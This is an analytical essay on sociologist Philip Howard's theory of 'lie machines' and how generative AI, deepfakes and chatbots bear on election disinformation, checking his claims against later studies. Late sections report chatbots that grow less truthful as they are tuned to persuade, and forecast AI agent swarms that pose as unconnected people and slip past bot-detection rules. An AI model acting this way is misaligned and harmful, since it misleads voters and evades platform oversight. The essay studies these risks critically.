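# Philip N. Howard's views on generative AI, deepfakes and election disinformation

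## Philip N. Howard and the argument of Lie Machines

Philip N. Howard is a sociologist and Professor of Internet Studies at the University of Oxford who studies how governments, parties and campaign consultants use digital technology to manage public opinion. Since 2023 he has written and spoken about generative AI as a tool of propaganda. Generative AI systems produce text, images, audio or video on request. They include large language models, which learn from text and power chatbots such as ChatGPT. They also include the tools used to make deepfakes, which are AI-made or AI-altered video, audio or images that show a real person saying or doing something they did not. Howard approached the subject with a theory he had set out in *Lie Machines*, which Yale University Press published in May 2020, two and a half years before ChatGPT was released.

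The theory grew out of Howard's long work on political campaigns. *New Media Campaigns and the Managed Citizen* (2006) was about American politicians and lobbyists who used the internet to manipulate voters and invade their privacy. Howard also studied "astroturf" movements, in which professionals fake grassroots support. *The Digital Origins of Dictatorship and Democracy* (2010) was more hopeful about what digital media could do for democratic movements in Muslim countries, and the Arab Spring followed soon after. Then authoritarian rulers learned the same techniques. According to Albana Dwonch (2020), in a review titled *Lie Machines*, Howard was surprised to see those rulers' methods appear in established democracies, above all in the Brexit referendum and the 2016 American election.

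At Oxford, Howard led the Computational Propaganda Project. Computational propaganda is the use of algorithms, automation and personal data to spread misleading political messages over social media. He now directs the university's Programme on Democracy and Technology, which started with an award from the European Research Council, according to Phil Howard's website. He has testified before the US Senate, the UK Parliament and the European Commission. In 2017 the Senate Intelligence Committee asked him to examine the Internet Research Agency (IRA), a Russian operation in St Petersburg that posed as Americans online. The IRA was small, with 40 to 100 employees and a budget of $10 million, according to the *Washington Post*'s review of the book, which the Oxford Internet Institute (2020) reposted as *Lie Machines review in the Washington Post*.

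Howard's other institution is the International Panel on the Information Environment (IPIE). The information environment is all the people, organisations and systems that collect, process, spread or act on information. In 2021, Himelfarb and Howard's *What's stunning about the misinformation trend* called for a body modelled on the UN's climate panel and backed by governments. The resulting panel is instead a nongovernmental organisation registered in Zurich. Steven Lee Myers reported that at its public launch in May 2023 it had more than 200 researchers from 55 countries, with Howard as chairman. Howard told Myers that judging individual falsehoods would be too hard for a panel of scientists, but that they could "look for infrastructural interference" and audit algorithms. The panel has since surveyed researchers and built a database of "GenAI incidents", its term for reported political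 uses of generative AI, harmful or not, around the national elections of 2024.

Himelfarb and Howard distinguish disinformation from misinformation, two terms that people often use interchangeably. Disinformation is false or misleading content that someone spreads on purpose. Misinformation is the broader term and also covers falsehoods that people share in good faith.

### The machine and its parts

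On his book page, Howard defines a lie machine as "a system of people and technologies" that puts out false messages "in the service of a political agenda". The system needs both false messages and a way to spread them, such as a network of fake accounts. Howard accordingly titled the book's three central chapters "Production", "Distribution" and "Marketing".

Troll armies, paid teams who write under false identities, produce the lies. According to Dwonch, the book describes how the IRA trained its staff after the Russian opposition politician Boris Nemtsov was murdered in 2015. The staff spread several conspiracy theories about the killing at once. The Russian state had used such teams at home before the IRA used them to target American voters. Private firms now sell the same service to parties and candidates.

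Platforms and bots handle distribution. The platforms' ranking algorithms determine what people see. Bots, which are accounts run wholly or partly by software, can spread information or bury it. In an interview with Dean Jackson (2017), *Philip Howard on Computational Propaganda's Challenge to Democracy*, Howard gave the example of Syria early in its civil war, when outsiders relied on Twitter for news from the ground. Automated accounts, which he linked to a firm in Bahrain, flooded the Syria hashtag with soap opera stories, football scores and beach pictures until it was not much use for following the war.

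Marketing means finding the audience on which a given lie will work. For this part, Howard interviewed people at two firms, one in Poland and one in Brazil, and gave both firms pseudonyms. Their work depends on data. A consultant who can combine voter files with credit card records can guess what a person is inclined to believe. The consultant can then use microtargeting, which means choosing or writing a message for a small group or one person based on data about them. According to a review of *Lie Machines* in the *BIISS Journal* (2021), Howard describes apps that told Brexit and Trump canvassers which doors to knock on and gave them a script suited to the resident's personality type. The canvassers then entered the residents' reactions, which headquarters used to refine the strategy.

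Howard and his colleague Samantha Bradshaw kept an inventory of countries with organised social media manipulation, meaning government, military or party teams trying to shape public opinion. They counted 28 countries in 2017 and 70 in the 2019 edition, and in the book Howard gives 70 as the figure for 2020. Seven of the countries (China, India, Iran, Pakistan, Russia, Saudi Arabia and Venezuela) also aimed campaigns at foreigners. The inventory records where researchers found evidence, so some of the rise may reflect better searching, and a country with one small team counts the same as Russia. Howard covers far fewer countries in detail in the book, and the *BIISS Journal*'s reviewer, writing from Bangladesh, complains that South and Southeast Asia get little more than passing mentions.

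### The £350 million claim, from start to finish

The British referendum of June 2016 is the book's clearest case of all the parts working together. Vote Leave, the official campaign for leaving the European Union, supplied the message that Britain was sending the EU £350 million a week and could spend the money on health care instead. The campaign kept using the number after the country's statistics authority said it was wrong.

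*Written evidence (DAD0019)*, by researchers at Bangor University's Network for Media and Persuasive Communication, lists the claim among the messages in the campaign's most widely seen Facebook adverts. One advert that Netimperative reproduced began with Turkey, warned of pressure on the health service and the border, mentioned the £350 million, and asked readers to click "No" to the question of whether this was good news.

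AggregateIQ, a Canadian data firm, did the marketing. Vote Leave spent more than £2.7 million on targeted adverts, according to Mobile Marketing Magazine's *Vote Leaves Brexit ads and targeting methods revealed by Facebook* (2018), with different adverts for people who cared about animal rights, the health service or immigration. Claudia Flores-Saviaga, in another review titled *Lie Machines*, writes that the campaign ran up to 450 types of advert against each other in A/B tests, showing rival versions to comparable groups and keeping whichever got the better response. Staff broke the results down by gender and region, then revised the adverts and tested again.

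In the days before the vote, nearly half the public believed the £350 million figure. This does not show how much the adverts contributed, because the claim was also on the side of the campaign's bus and in the news for weeks. The case also stretches the idea of a lie machine a little, because Vote Leave needed no troll army or bots, only its own staff, a contractor and Facebook's ordinary advertising service.

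### How many votes did the adverts move?

In late 2018 Howard estimated that Vote Leave's excess spending had converted more than 800,000 voters in the final days of the EU referendum campaign. The Electoral Commission had found that Vote Leave broke its £7 million spending limit by nearly £450,000, because it had worked to a common plan with a smaller group, BeLeave, whose money went to AggregateIQ. Four British citizens living abroad asked the High Court to rule the referendum unlawful, and Howard wrote an expert report for them. In the claimants' press release, ResponseSource's *Illegal Vote Leave advertising overspend on Facebook altered EU referendum result*, he called it "very likely" that the excess spending had changed the outcome.

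The calculation has three inputs, which Anthony Masters, in *Did Vote Leave's overspending win the referendum for Brexit?*, lists. About 80 million Facebook users saw the adverts during the period of overspending, 10% of them clicked, and 10% of those who clicked changed their vote:

80,000,000 × 0.10 × 0.10 = 800,000

Leave won by 17,410,742 votes to 16,141,241, a margin of 1,269,501. Each voter who switches sides changes the margin by two, so 634,751 switches would have reversed the result. With Howard's other two inputs held fixed, the adverts decided the referendum only if at least 7.9% of the people who clicked then switched sides.

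The reach of 80 million cannot be right, though, because it exceeds the population of the United Kingdom. According to Masters, Howard added up the daily audiences, so someone who saw adverts on three days counted as three people. James Ball, in *We Remainers need to stop trying to convince ourselves*, gives figures of about 46.5 million voters, 55% of them on Facebook, which puts the ceiling at roughly 25.6 million people. The table repeats the calculation for both audiences, keeping the click rate at 10%.

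| Share of clickers who switch | Votes moved, 80 million reached | Votes moved, 25.6 million reached |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 2,000,000 | 639,000 |
| 10% (Howard's figure) | 800,000 | 256,000 |
| 5% | 400,000 | 128,000 |
| 1% | 80,000 | 26,000 |
| 0.1% | 8,000 | 2,600 |

Even if every voter on Facebook saw an advert, about a quarter of those who clicked would have had to change sides. Howard's figure of 10% was already generous, since it amounts to one switched vote for every hundred people who saw an advert. Ball cites a review of 49 studies which suggested that political advertising has no effect at all. Ball also doubts that many people went from Remain to Leave. An advert is more likely to win over the undecided or get a lukewarm supporter to the polls, and a vote from someone who would otherwise have stayed at home shifts the margin by one, while a switched vote shifts it by two. If all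 the gains had come from people who would otherwise have stayed at home, the adverts would have had to produce the whole margin of 1.27 million votes.

Howard's calculation also didn't account for the other side's adverts. Remain campaigners reported spending £19.3 million in total and Leave campaigners £13.3 million, according to Hickinbottom's (2019) Court of Appeal judgment in *Wilson & Ors, R (On the Application Of) v The Prime Minister*. It does help Howard's case that the main Remain campaign stopped its digital advertising on the last day because it had reached its spending limit, while Vote Leave carried on past its own.

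In *Susan Wilson and Others v The Prime Minister and Others*, Ouseley (2018) refused permission because the claim was late and lacked merit, and the Court of Appeal upheld the refusal. Howard's estimate fails on its arithmetic alone, so he had no good grounds for saying the adverts swayed enough people to change the result, though they may have swayed some.

Howard also makes a more careful argument in the book, that a lie machine need not persuade most people because one or two percentage points in a closely fought district can turn 50–50 into 51–49. He is right that a small effect could matter, but this doesn't establish that there was one. The *Washington Post*'s reviewer thought the best analysis suggested that the Russian campaign of 2016 had not changed the election result.

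### Bots and junk news: the disputed measures

Critics have also challenged two of the Oxford project's basic measurements, one of which is its count of bots. In *Bots and Automation over Twitter during the Second U.S. Presidential Debate*, Kollanyi, Howard and Woolley (2016) collected tweets with the main debate hashtags and estimated how much of the traffic was automated. In such studies, the project classed an account as highly automated if it posted at least 50 times a day on the hashtags being studied. Florian Gallwitz, a computer scientist, and Michael Kreil, a data journalist, object that many people post that much.

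The objection is serious because the rule inflates the statistic that made headlines. Someone who posts 60 times in a day generates as much traffic as 60 people who post once. If researchers call the busiest accounts bots, "bots" will produce a large share of the tweets even if no software is involved. The rule can also miss real bots that post at a human pace. Howard had told Jackson that many fake accounts now came with Facebook profiles, SIM cards and Gmail addresses that made them look like real voters.

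Howard's wording is a partial defence. In his academic work he writes of "highly automated accounts", as the Oxford Internet Institute noted in *How Bots Win Friends and Influence People* (2017). He sometimes checked accounts by messaging them and accusing them of being bots, and he said that once in a while a human wrote back to deny it. He was honest to say so, but those replies confirm that the method also flags humans, so the early bot figures are better read as counts of very heavy posters.

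The other disputed measure is "junk news", Howard's term for sensational, extremist, conspiratorial or severely biased political material presented as news. In the book he reports that during the 2016 campaign users shared as many links to junk or extremist content as to professional journalism. Erik Wemple in the *Washington Post* and Elizabeth Harrington in the *Washington Free Beacon* charged that the research was biased against Donald Trump's voters. Dwonch, a far friendlier reader, also wondered whether Howard meant the book as a critique of the right alone. According to Diplomatic Courier's *A Modern Cautionary Tale*, Howard holds that lie machines serve no single ideology but that the far right has been especially susceptible to junk news.

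That could well be true, and a lopsided result doesn't prove that the method is biased. The problem is the definition, because coders of different politics may disagree about what counts as "severely biased". Since a story can also be sensational and slanted without being false, a count of junk links is not a count of lies, though a reader of a book called *Lie Machines* could easily take it for one.

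### What Howard expected from AI

Howard was thinking about AI well before the book. In 2017 Jackson asked him which coming technology would do the most damage, and gave the example of video editing that could make people appear to say things they had not said (in effect, deepfakes). Howard granted that this could be a problem but was more concerned about two others. The first was bots that could hold a conversation, engaging "people who really can't tell that they're engaging a bot". The second was personal data from the internet of things, everyday objects with sensors and a network connection. He said campaigns already merged credit card, health and voter records, and would soon be able to add data from people's cars, phones and lightbulbs.

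Both predictions also appear in *Lie Machines*, with a briefer warning about virtual and augmented reality. Flores-Saviaga reports that Howard expected AI to help generate political lies as well as distribute them, and fake users to become as interactive as friends and family. Sensor data would let propagandists tailor messages to each person. Howard expected foreign governments to use these techniques in influence operations. He thought it was only a matter of time before political parties in democracies also used AI on each other and on the public.

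## What Howard says generative AI adds to propaganda

Howard's most detailed known remarks on generative AI are in Foreign Press' *The Global Information Environment is at Risk*, an interview that he and Sheldon Himelfarb, the IPIE's other co-founder, gave over Labor Day weekend in 2023, nine months after ChatGPT's release. The IPIE had just surveyed 289 researchers, and 54% expected the information environment in the countries they studied to get worse, while 12% expected it to improve. The interviewer asked Howard why so many were pessimistic.

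Howard gave two reasons for other people's pessimism. Twitter had stopped giving researchers its data, and there were more and more examples of large language models and "Chat GPT-type applications that generate scary stuff", by which he meant more deepfake videos, "complex ad campaigns" and misinformation produced very quickly. He made these claims himself, then passed on his colleagues' worry that ChatGPT would let the average person produce large amounts of "junk text" and spread it over social media. He probably shared that worry, but he didn't say so. He offered no figures or cases.

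Howard also used the term "large language models" loosely. Language models write text, while other kinds of generative systems make deepfake videos. Elsewhere in the interview he said that large language models are usually involved in choosing the posts in a person's feed, but in 2023 platforms mostly used other kinds of machine learning for that. It is safer to read the term in these remarks as meaning recent AI in general.

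Howard's worry about the average person goes further than *Lie Machines*, in which producing lies in bulk takes an organisation with recruits, training and a payroll. If one person with a chatbot can do the same work, many more people can run the production side of a lie machine, though they still have to reach an audience.

In 2017, Howard worried more about conversational bots than about faked video. By 2023 such bots were easy to build, but he did not mention them when he talked about deepfakes and the quantity of text AI could produce.

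### Howard's later statements

The other statements from 2023 add little. *Exorcizing the ghost in the machine*, a summary of a podcast with Howard by the data company Calligo, is undated but comes from soon after the IPIE's launch. It says that trolls used to steal the photos and biographies of real people, and that AI now generates new faces and personas that get past the platforms' detection software. This makes sense, because an investigator can trace a stolen photo to its owner but can't do that with a generated face. The wording is Calligo's, and it isn't clear how much of the point is Howard's. According to Calligo, Howard also speculated that companies may have scraped every Gmail message of the last 25 years to train language models, though Gmail only opened in 2004.

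In the autumn Howard was on a podcast from CASBS, a behavioural sciences centre at Stanford. The show notes mention generative AI only as a possible way to help researchers pull scientific knowledge together. In the IPIE announcement of the 2023 survey, Howard commented on coming elections and the need for platforms to provide accurate information, but did not mention AI.

In September 2024 the panel published a second survey, of 412 researchers. According to IPIE's *Global Information Environment Faces Escalating Threats, Experts Warn* (2024), 63% thought that AI-generated text, images, voices and videos had already harmed the information environment, and 67% were worried about the next five years. Howard, by then the panel's president, was quoted warning about the owners of social media platforms, while Wendy Chun, who chaired the panel's group on AI audits, warned about AI. In IPIE's *Truth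 and Trust* (2024), a November press release for a talk in Lisbon, Howard again spoke about platforms, as well as "weaponized" information, and Himelfarb spoke about AI.

Howard returned to deepfakes in February 2025, when President Emmanuel Macron of France promoted an AI summit in Paris with a montage of fake clips of himself. In the BBC's *Macron shares his deepfakes for AI summit attention*, Howard said that people were increasingly using AI in "innovative, sometimes playful ways", but that such videos often came out when "the guidelines on public communication are not clear". Two other experts in the article were harsher and said that Macron was normalising deepfakes. That May, the IPIE (2025) press release for the panel's study of AI in the 2024 elections quoted Inga Trauthig, who led the analysis, and Sebastián Valenzuela, the panel's chief science officer, but not Howard.

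His most specific warnings about generative AI are therefore also his earliest. This doesn't necessarily mean he changed his mind, since an organisation with several spokespeople will divide topics among them. But it would be a mistake to attribute everything the IPIE has since published on AI to him.

Howard does not say in any of these statements that AI will persuade people by tailoring messages to them individually. The closest he comes is the phrase "complex ad campaigns," so the claim has to rest on the predictions in *Lie Machines*.

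### More text, same number of readers?

The claim about volume is that cheaper production will bring more misinformation. Simon, Altay and Mercier (2023), in *Misinformation reloaded?*, accepted that supply might grow but doubted that people would consume much more of it. Misinformation was already cheap to make and usually free to read, yet the average internet user saw very little. Most of it went to a small group of very active users, distinguished by strong partisanship or low trust in institutions. They argued that extra supply would matter only if people were looking for misinformation and failing to find it, and anyone who wanted it could already find plenty.

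They also argue that the audience's attention is limited. Suppose a troll writes 100 posts and the audience for that sort of material has time for 20,000 views, or 200 per post. If the troll uses a language model to produce 10,000 posts and the audience doesn't grow, each post gets two views and the total is still 20,000.

This is a good argument about the average reader and a serious problem for the "junk text" worry, but it works less well when the aim is to bury something. The accounts that flooded the Syria hashtag succeeded because attention is limited, whether or not anyone wanted to read about soap operas. Generative AI makes that tactic easier where posts appear in chronological order, though a platform that ranks posts can push the filler down.

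Average consumption is also a poor guide to the effect of a single forgery, such as a fake document released two days before a vote. Simon, Altay and Mercier acknowledge that most of their evidence comes from rich democracies with competitive media. In a country with few reliable outlets, or in a language that few foreign propagandists can write, the supply of convincing lies may really have been limited until now.

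Altay, a prominent sceptic, was later lead author of the 2024 survey report from the IPIE, Howard's own panel.

Wack, Ehrett, Linvill and colleagues (2025), in *Generative propaganda*, studied a propaganda site with ties to Russia before and after it began using generative AI. After the change, the site published more articles and covered a wider range of subjects. In a survey experiment, the later articles were about as persuasive as the earlier ones. The increase in output supports Howard's claim, in this case, that AI produces misinformation quickly. These findings don't show whether the extra articles attracted more readers.

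OpenAI's account of two campaigns it stopped in 2026 suggests why the difference matters. The Record reported in October 2026, in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, that the company had banned accounts behind both. The Russian operators had set up a front research centre in Latin America, whose local staff apparently didn't know whom they were working for. They also used ChatGPT to fake leaked documents, and some of the claims spread widely enough that officials had to deny them. The Iranian operators invented seven journalists and got nearly 100 articles published or republished in about a dozen outlets. The AI-written comments they posted on social media seem to have attracted little attention.

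The comments were the closest to mass-produced junk text, and they did worst. The operators did better when they had an institution or news outlet to carry their material. This fits both the objection about attention and the emphasis on distribution in Howard's book. But these are only two campaigns, and OpenAI can only report on operators who used its products and got caught. An official denial proves that a claim spread, but not that anyone believed it.

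### Cloned voices and faces

Deepfakes pose a different threat, because a good one can do harm even if the volume of propaganda stays the same. Voice-cloning software identifies what makes a voice recognisable from a recording, then generates speech in that voice from any script. Video tools can put a person's face on someone else's body, or alter the mouth in real footage to match new words. The montage that Macron shared put his face into a 1980s disco video, a hair tutorial and the action series *MacGyver*.

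This gives a propagandist false evidence. Vote Leave's £350 million figure was an assertion that a sceptical voter could look up, whereas a fake recording of a candidate admitting to a bribe appears to settle the matter by itself. Forgers used to need a skilled impersonator or editor to make something like this, but now they need a few minutes of the candidate's speeches. Audio is especially hard to check because it has no visible hands or lips to inspect.

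Simon, Altay and Mercier were unimpressed by this too. They wrote that Photoshop had made convincing fake pictures possible for decades, yet fact-checkers still had more trouble with crude edits and real pictures taken out of context. Propagandists may prefer a rough fake to a polished one if it looks more authentic. The comparison with Photoshop is fair for still images but weaker for voices, because no ordinary program of the 1990s or 2000s let an amateur imitate the prime minister's voice.

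They also made a calculation about quality. Generative AI can improve reliable news too, and people see far more reliable news than misinformation. For AI to tip the balance, they said, it would have to increase the appeal of misinformation 20 to 100 times as much as the appeal of reliable content. The arithmetic is simple. If misinformation is a share *m* of what people read, then for both kinds of content to gain the same number of readers, the percentage gain for misinformation must be larger by a factor of

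(1 − *m*) / *m*

which is 19 when *m* is 5% and 99 when *m* is 1%. This is a reasonable test of whether AI will make the news as a whole less accurate. It doesn't rule out serious damage from one fake, because a cloned voice telling people in one district that the polls have closed would hardly register in the total.

AI-generated video can fool people. In March 2026, Gérard Araud, a former French ambassador to Israel, shared an AI-generated video of missiles destroying buildings in Tel Aviv. Valenzuela and Herasimenka (2026) give this example in *A Policy Playbook to Inoculate the Public Against AI Text Falsehoods*, but they think policymakers worry too much about video. Both work with the IPIE, and their article draws on the panel's review of randomised experiments on AI-made misinformation.

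The review combined 60 effects from 24 publications with 33,801 participants, according to the Social Science Research Council's *The Persuasive Risks of Generative AI Misinformation and the Evidence on Countermeasures*. People in the more recent studies were more sceptical of fake images and video than people in older ones, and they found AI-written text more accurate and credible. Valenzuela and Herasimenka say people now often find false text from a language model more believable than true information. They credit the scepticism about images to public awareness, which grew partly because people spent years mocking errors such as seven-fingered hands.

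The trend in text is bad news, and it gives some support to the worry Howard passed on from colleagues in 2023, although they were talking about the amount of junk text, not its credibility. The trend in images is less reassuring than it looks. Different experiments used different fakes, which may explain some of the change over time. If people learned to spot fakes by counting fingers, that skill won't help against a generator that gets hands right. Participants asked to rate credibility will also look harder than someone casually scrolling. Most of the studies come from the United States and Western Europe.

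Scepticism also has a drawback, which researchers call the "liar's dividend". Once everyone knows that recordings can be faked, a politician can dismiss a real one. Simon, Altay and Mercier reply that politicians did this before generative AI, as when Donald Trump questioned whether the *Access Hollywood* tape was authentic. They think such a denial depends mostly on whether people already trust the person making it. That is probably true of committed supporters, but everyone else will surely find a denial more plausible when cheap voice cloning exists.

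### Tailoring and conversation

Howard's recent statements offer the least support for the claim about personalisation, but it follows most directly from the marketing side of his book. A campaign like Vote Leave could test hundreds of adverts on different groups, whereas a language model could write a separate advert for each voter, or talk to each of them.

In 2023 Simon, Altay and Mercier objected that generative AI does nothing to improve the advertising systems that deliver a message to its target, and that reaching people costs more than writing the message. They also argued that experiments on tailored political messages had found small effects that depended on the context, and that the models of the time had no direct information about the people they were writing for. This last objection is weaker now, since chatbots can remember earlier conversations and a campaign can paste a voter's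 file into the prompt.

They set aside as "entirely speculative" the possibility that chatbots could befriend people online in large numbers and then feed them misinformation. Howard warned of nearly the same thing in 2017.

Hackenburg, Tappin, Hewitt and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational Artificial Intelligence*, published in *Science*, ran the largest test so far of what makes a political chatbot persuasive. In three experiments, 76,977 adults in the United Kingdom took part, and the researchers used 19 language models and 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100, talked with a model that was trying to persuade them, and rated it again. A comparison group had no persuasive conversation. The researchers then varied the chatbot in ways that a campaign might:

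| Change to the chatbot | Effect on persuasion |
|---|---|
| Giving it information about the participant | Less than 1 point more on the 100-point scale |
| Telling it to use facts and evidence | About 10.6 points of movement, against 8.3 with a basic prompt (27% more) |
| Training it further to be persuasive | Up to 51% more |

Tailoring helped the least of the three. Instructing the chatbot to give many facts added more than two points and required no personal data. One method of persuasion training used a second model to predict which of several possible replies would be most convincing, and the chatbot sent that one.

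The researchers checked 466,769 claims the models made and found that the claims were often wrong. Changes that made a model more persuasive also tended to make it less accurate. For someone studying lie machines, this is the most worrying result in the paper, because a campaign that only wanted the most persuasive chatbot would end up with a less truthful one, even if nobody had asked it to lie.

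These results count against the part of Howard's forecast that depends on data from phones, cars and lightbulbs. If knowing a voter's politics and background adds less than a point, data from the voter's devices seems unlikely to add much. His worry about conversation seems much better supported. Valenzuela and Herasimenka likewise write that chatbots seem substantially more persuasive than fixed messages, which most of the experiments in the IPIE's review used.

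Campaigns would struggle to get voters to have this conversation. Participants in the experiment had agreed to talk about politics, and most voters will not do that with a campaign's chatbot. If one voter in a thousand did, and each moved by 10.6 points, the average across the electorate would move by about a hundredth of a point. A campaign would have to find undecided voters in close districts and keep them talking, or influence a chatbot that people already use for other things. Voters can also move a few points on a scale without changing their vote.

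### AI swarms

Schroeder, Cha, Baronchelli and colleagues (2026), who come from several fields, expect AI agents to get around part of this difficulty by joining conversations that people are already having. *How Malicious AI Swarms Can Threaten Democracy* describes a swarm as many AI-controlled accounts that work together towards a goal, each with its own identity and memory. The agents enter online communities, vary what they write, watch how people respond and adjust, with little human supervision.

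Older botnets repeated the same message, which made them fairly easy to find. A swarm could look like fifty unconnected people who happen to agree. The Oxford project's 50-posts-a-day rule would not catch agents that each post twice a day. The researchers worry most about false consensus, where people change their views, or keep quiet about them, because they think everyone around them disagrees. No single post has to be very persuasive for this to work.

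A swarm would combine the jobs that *Lie Machines* divides among trolls, bots and consultants, since the same agents would write the lies, spread them and learn which audience each one suits. Its agents would also closely resemble the sociable fake users that Howard predicted. But the paper is a forecast and doesn't measure a working swarm's effect on an election. The agents would still need accounts that the platforms don't remove, and they would need to earn the trust of communities whose members may know one another. The technical obstacles are shrinking fast, because teams of AI agents already do long and complicated work in other fields, but it is much less certain how much a swarm could change people's minds.

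## Why Howard stresses platform owners and closed data, and what remedies follow

Cheap fakes still need an audience, and on social media the platform's software mostly determines who gets one. Howard said more about this than about generative AI in his 2023 interview with Foreign Press. He argued that social media "privileges the junk", with sensational posts, swearing and titles in capital letters attracting attention while ordinary news gets less. He said people had at times been able to "game that feed", and he worried that during wildfires and health emergencies the best information might not reach the people who need it. Researchers can't tell how often this happens, because the companies don't share their data or explain their algorithms.

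The software in question is a recommender system, which predicts what each user will respond to and puts those posts first. In a simple version, the system estimates from past behaviour how likely a user is to click on, comment on or share each post, then adds up the estimates, giving more weight to the responses the company values most:

score = (1 × chance of a click) + (5 × chance of a comment) + (10 × chance of a share)

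The weights here are invented. Suppose a report on the budget has a 10% chance of a click and a 1% chance each of a comment and a share, which gives it a score of 0.25. An outrageous fake with the same chance of a click, but a 4% chance of a comment and a 3% chance of a share, scores 0.60 and ranks above the report. The formula doesn't take into account whether a post is true. A propagandist can also use fake accounts to comment on and share a post, which makes it look more engaging than it is.

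Howard said loosely that large language models choose these posts, then immediately described the systems more accurately as ones that evaluate a person's clicks, preferences and searches. A platform can use a language model, which predicts text, to work out what a post is about, but it uses a recommender to predict behaviour. The slip matters a little because it suggests that ChatGPT's arrival changed how feeds work, when the problem Howard was describing is older than ChatGPT.

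Recommenders rank posts and don't share out views equally, so someone who posts 10,000 versions of a lie has 10,000 chances for one to spread widely. This weakens one objection to the worry about AI-written junk, that more posts would only divide the same attention more thinly. Howard didn't make this argument in the interview, and it needs testing.

He also left out an opposing pressure on platforms. The Free Speech Union, a British campaign group, told a parliamentary inquiry that platforms have a financial reason to bury or remove offensive material because advertisers don't want to appear beside it.

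### Four surveys of experts

The IPIE has surveyed researchers every year since 2023. One of the questions is whether they expect the information environment to get better or worse. The table draws on Foreign Press for 2023, Advanced Television's *Survey* (2024), IPIE's *Trust Under Threat* (2025) and the launch notice for the latest edition, the Social Science Research Council's *IPIE Global Expert Survey 2026* (2026).

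| Year | Respondents | Expected it to get worse | Other findings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 289 | 54% | 72% called lack of access to platform data the major barrier to research |
| 2024 | 412 in 66 countries | 63% | Platform owners ranked as the greatest threat; 63% said AI-made content had already done harm |
| 2025 | 438 in 76 countries | 72% | 75% called platforms' lack of accountability a major threat |
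| 2026 | 470 in 71 countries | About 75% | Unaccountable platforms remained a bigger concern than generative AI, though worry about AI video grew |

Howard's comments on the surveys have mostly been about power. In 2023 he said that mainstream parties were spending campaign money on advertising that election officials never saw. In 2024 he called the unchecked power of platform owners, "be they billionaire entrepreneurs, foreign governments or parent companies", a grave risk.

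The 2024 report named no owners, but Howard did. In *Social media owners top global survey of misinformation concerns* (Milmo, 2024), he mentioned reports that X excessively promoted the posts of its owner, Elon Musk. He also mentioned politicians' fears that the Chinese government could put pressure on TikTok, whose parent company, ByteDance, is based in Beijing. TikTok's chief executive had said the company's owner was "not an agent of China or any other country". The two complaints are not equally strong, because X reportedly did promote Musk's posts, while the pressure on TikTok is only a possibility.

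Some platform owners now control a chatbot as well as a feed. According to The Debrief, people on X often ask Musk's chatbot, Grok, to check posts and treat its answers as authoritative. In 2025, however, the Tow Center for Digital Journalism found that Grok 3 got 94% of the questions wrong in a test of identifying news. Howard's concern about owners is therefore more relevant to AI than his own remarks made it.

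Howard co-edited the 2025 report, in which experts rated search engines well above social media, recommender systems and AI. Sithole's *Rising alarm in the information environment* quotes him as concluding that "the technology is not inherently the issue" and that governance determines its impact. That conclusion doesn't follow from the ratings, because search engines also belong to large private companies that keep their algorithms secret. Search engines may rate higher because people type in what they want to know, which is a difference in the technology. The 2026 launch notice includes no comment from Howard.

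Such surveys may not be representative. In 2025 the response rate was 17%, so the panel must have approached about 2,600 people to get 438 answers, and the most worried may have been the most eager to reply. The panel found the people it approached through their publications, professional associations, academic networks and targeted invitations. In 2024 the answers came mainly from the United States and western Europe.

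The respondents weren't a random sample, and the mix changed between years. In 2024, 75% of experts in "global majority" countries, roughly those outside the rich West, were pessimistic, against 63% overall, so recruiting more people from those countries would raise the overall figure even if nobody changed their mind. If the samples had been random, the rise from 54% to 72% would be far too large to be due to chance, but the further rise of about three points in 2026 would not.

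The respondents' profession also matters. Weikmann, Wouters and colleagues (2026), in *On the same page?*, surveyed almost a hundred people who work against disinformation in Europe and found that fact-checkers were more confident about tackling AI-made disinformation than academics or journalists were. The IPIE surveys are good evidence of what researchers worry about, but they can't establish that the information environment got worse or that platform owners do more damage than AI, because nobody measured either.

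### Labels and corrections

Asked in 2023 what policies experts recommended, Howard answered "content labeling and providing accurate information", and added that it wasn't yet clear whether governments could enforce them. This advice comes from IPIE's *Strategies for Improving the Global Information Environment* (2023), which lists him as one of nine drafting authors. The reviewers started with 4,798 papers, and Himelfarb described the report as a look at 5,000 studies, but only 588 of the papers had evidence about countermeasures. For the statistics, the reviewers pooled 43 experiments from 18 papers.

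IPIE's *Platform Responses to Misinformation* (2023) reports the results for labels. In a typical experiment, some people saw a false post with a label such as "disputed", others saw it without one, and both groups rated how believable it was. The reviewers divided the difference between the groups by the standard deviation, a measure of how much individual answers vary. The average effect was 0.72, but individual results ranged from 0.09 to 2.88. The average for political falsehoods was 0.35. If answers follow a bell curve, the typical person who saw a label on a political falsehood was more sceptical than about 64% of those who saw none, compared with 50% if labels had no effect.

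That is useful, but most participants were American, the experiments measured belief rather than votes, and the papers date from before 2023. In the panel's 2026 review of AI-made misinformation, Valenzuela and Herasimenka are less enthusiastic about labels. They write that a label's effect depends heavily on its wording, design and source, and that a bad one can backfire.

Labels also differ in what they tell readers. "Disputed" concerns whether a post is true, but "made with AI" concerns only where it came from, and a campaign can use AI for an honest advert or lie without it. AI labels are also far from universal. Simon (2026), in *AI is becoming an information gateway*, reports that an average of 24% of people across nine countries had seen one in the previous week.

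The 2026 review found more consistent results for accurate information given in advance, such as a short explanation of how AI systems produce text and make errors. This information lowered the credibility of misinformation by 0.17 to 0.43 standard deviations. But a warning can make people suspicious of news in general. Tulin, Pantazi and colleagues showed participants videos explaining how ChatGPT and Midjourney, an image generator, can produce political disinformation or art. Afterwards the participants called more news false but were no better at telling true news from false.

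*Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking* describes two experiments with 1,223 people who read a misleading AI-written article. Warning them beforehand lowered their trust in AI but did not significantly reduce the article's influence. A disclaimer had no effect either. Debunking the article did reduce its influence, and debunking combined with a warning eliminated it. Specific corrections therefore look like the safest choice, but writing them takes time that a campaign may not have when a fake recording appears the day before a vote.

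### Who decides what is false?

The Free Speech Union objects to the "misinformation" framing. Its main example is the theory that Covid-19 escaped from a laboratory in Wuhan. In 2020, fact-checkers and researchers called this a conspiracy theory, and platforms removed posts about it. By late 2021, however, the head of the World Health Organization (WHO) said that nobody could rule out a laboratory accident. Masks are another example. The WHO and the British government advised healthy people against wearing them until June 2020, and platforms later removed posts that questioned whether masks worked.

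The group also calls the concern about misinformation a moral panic, and cites an estimate that misinformation makes up about 0.1% of what people in the UK read as news. A single fake could still do damage even if the average is that low. The Covid examples are harder to answer because the origin of the virus remains unsettled, which shows that the platforms were too confident.

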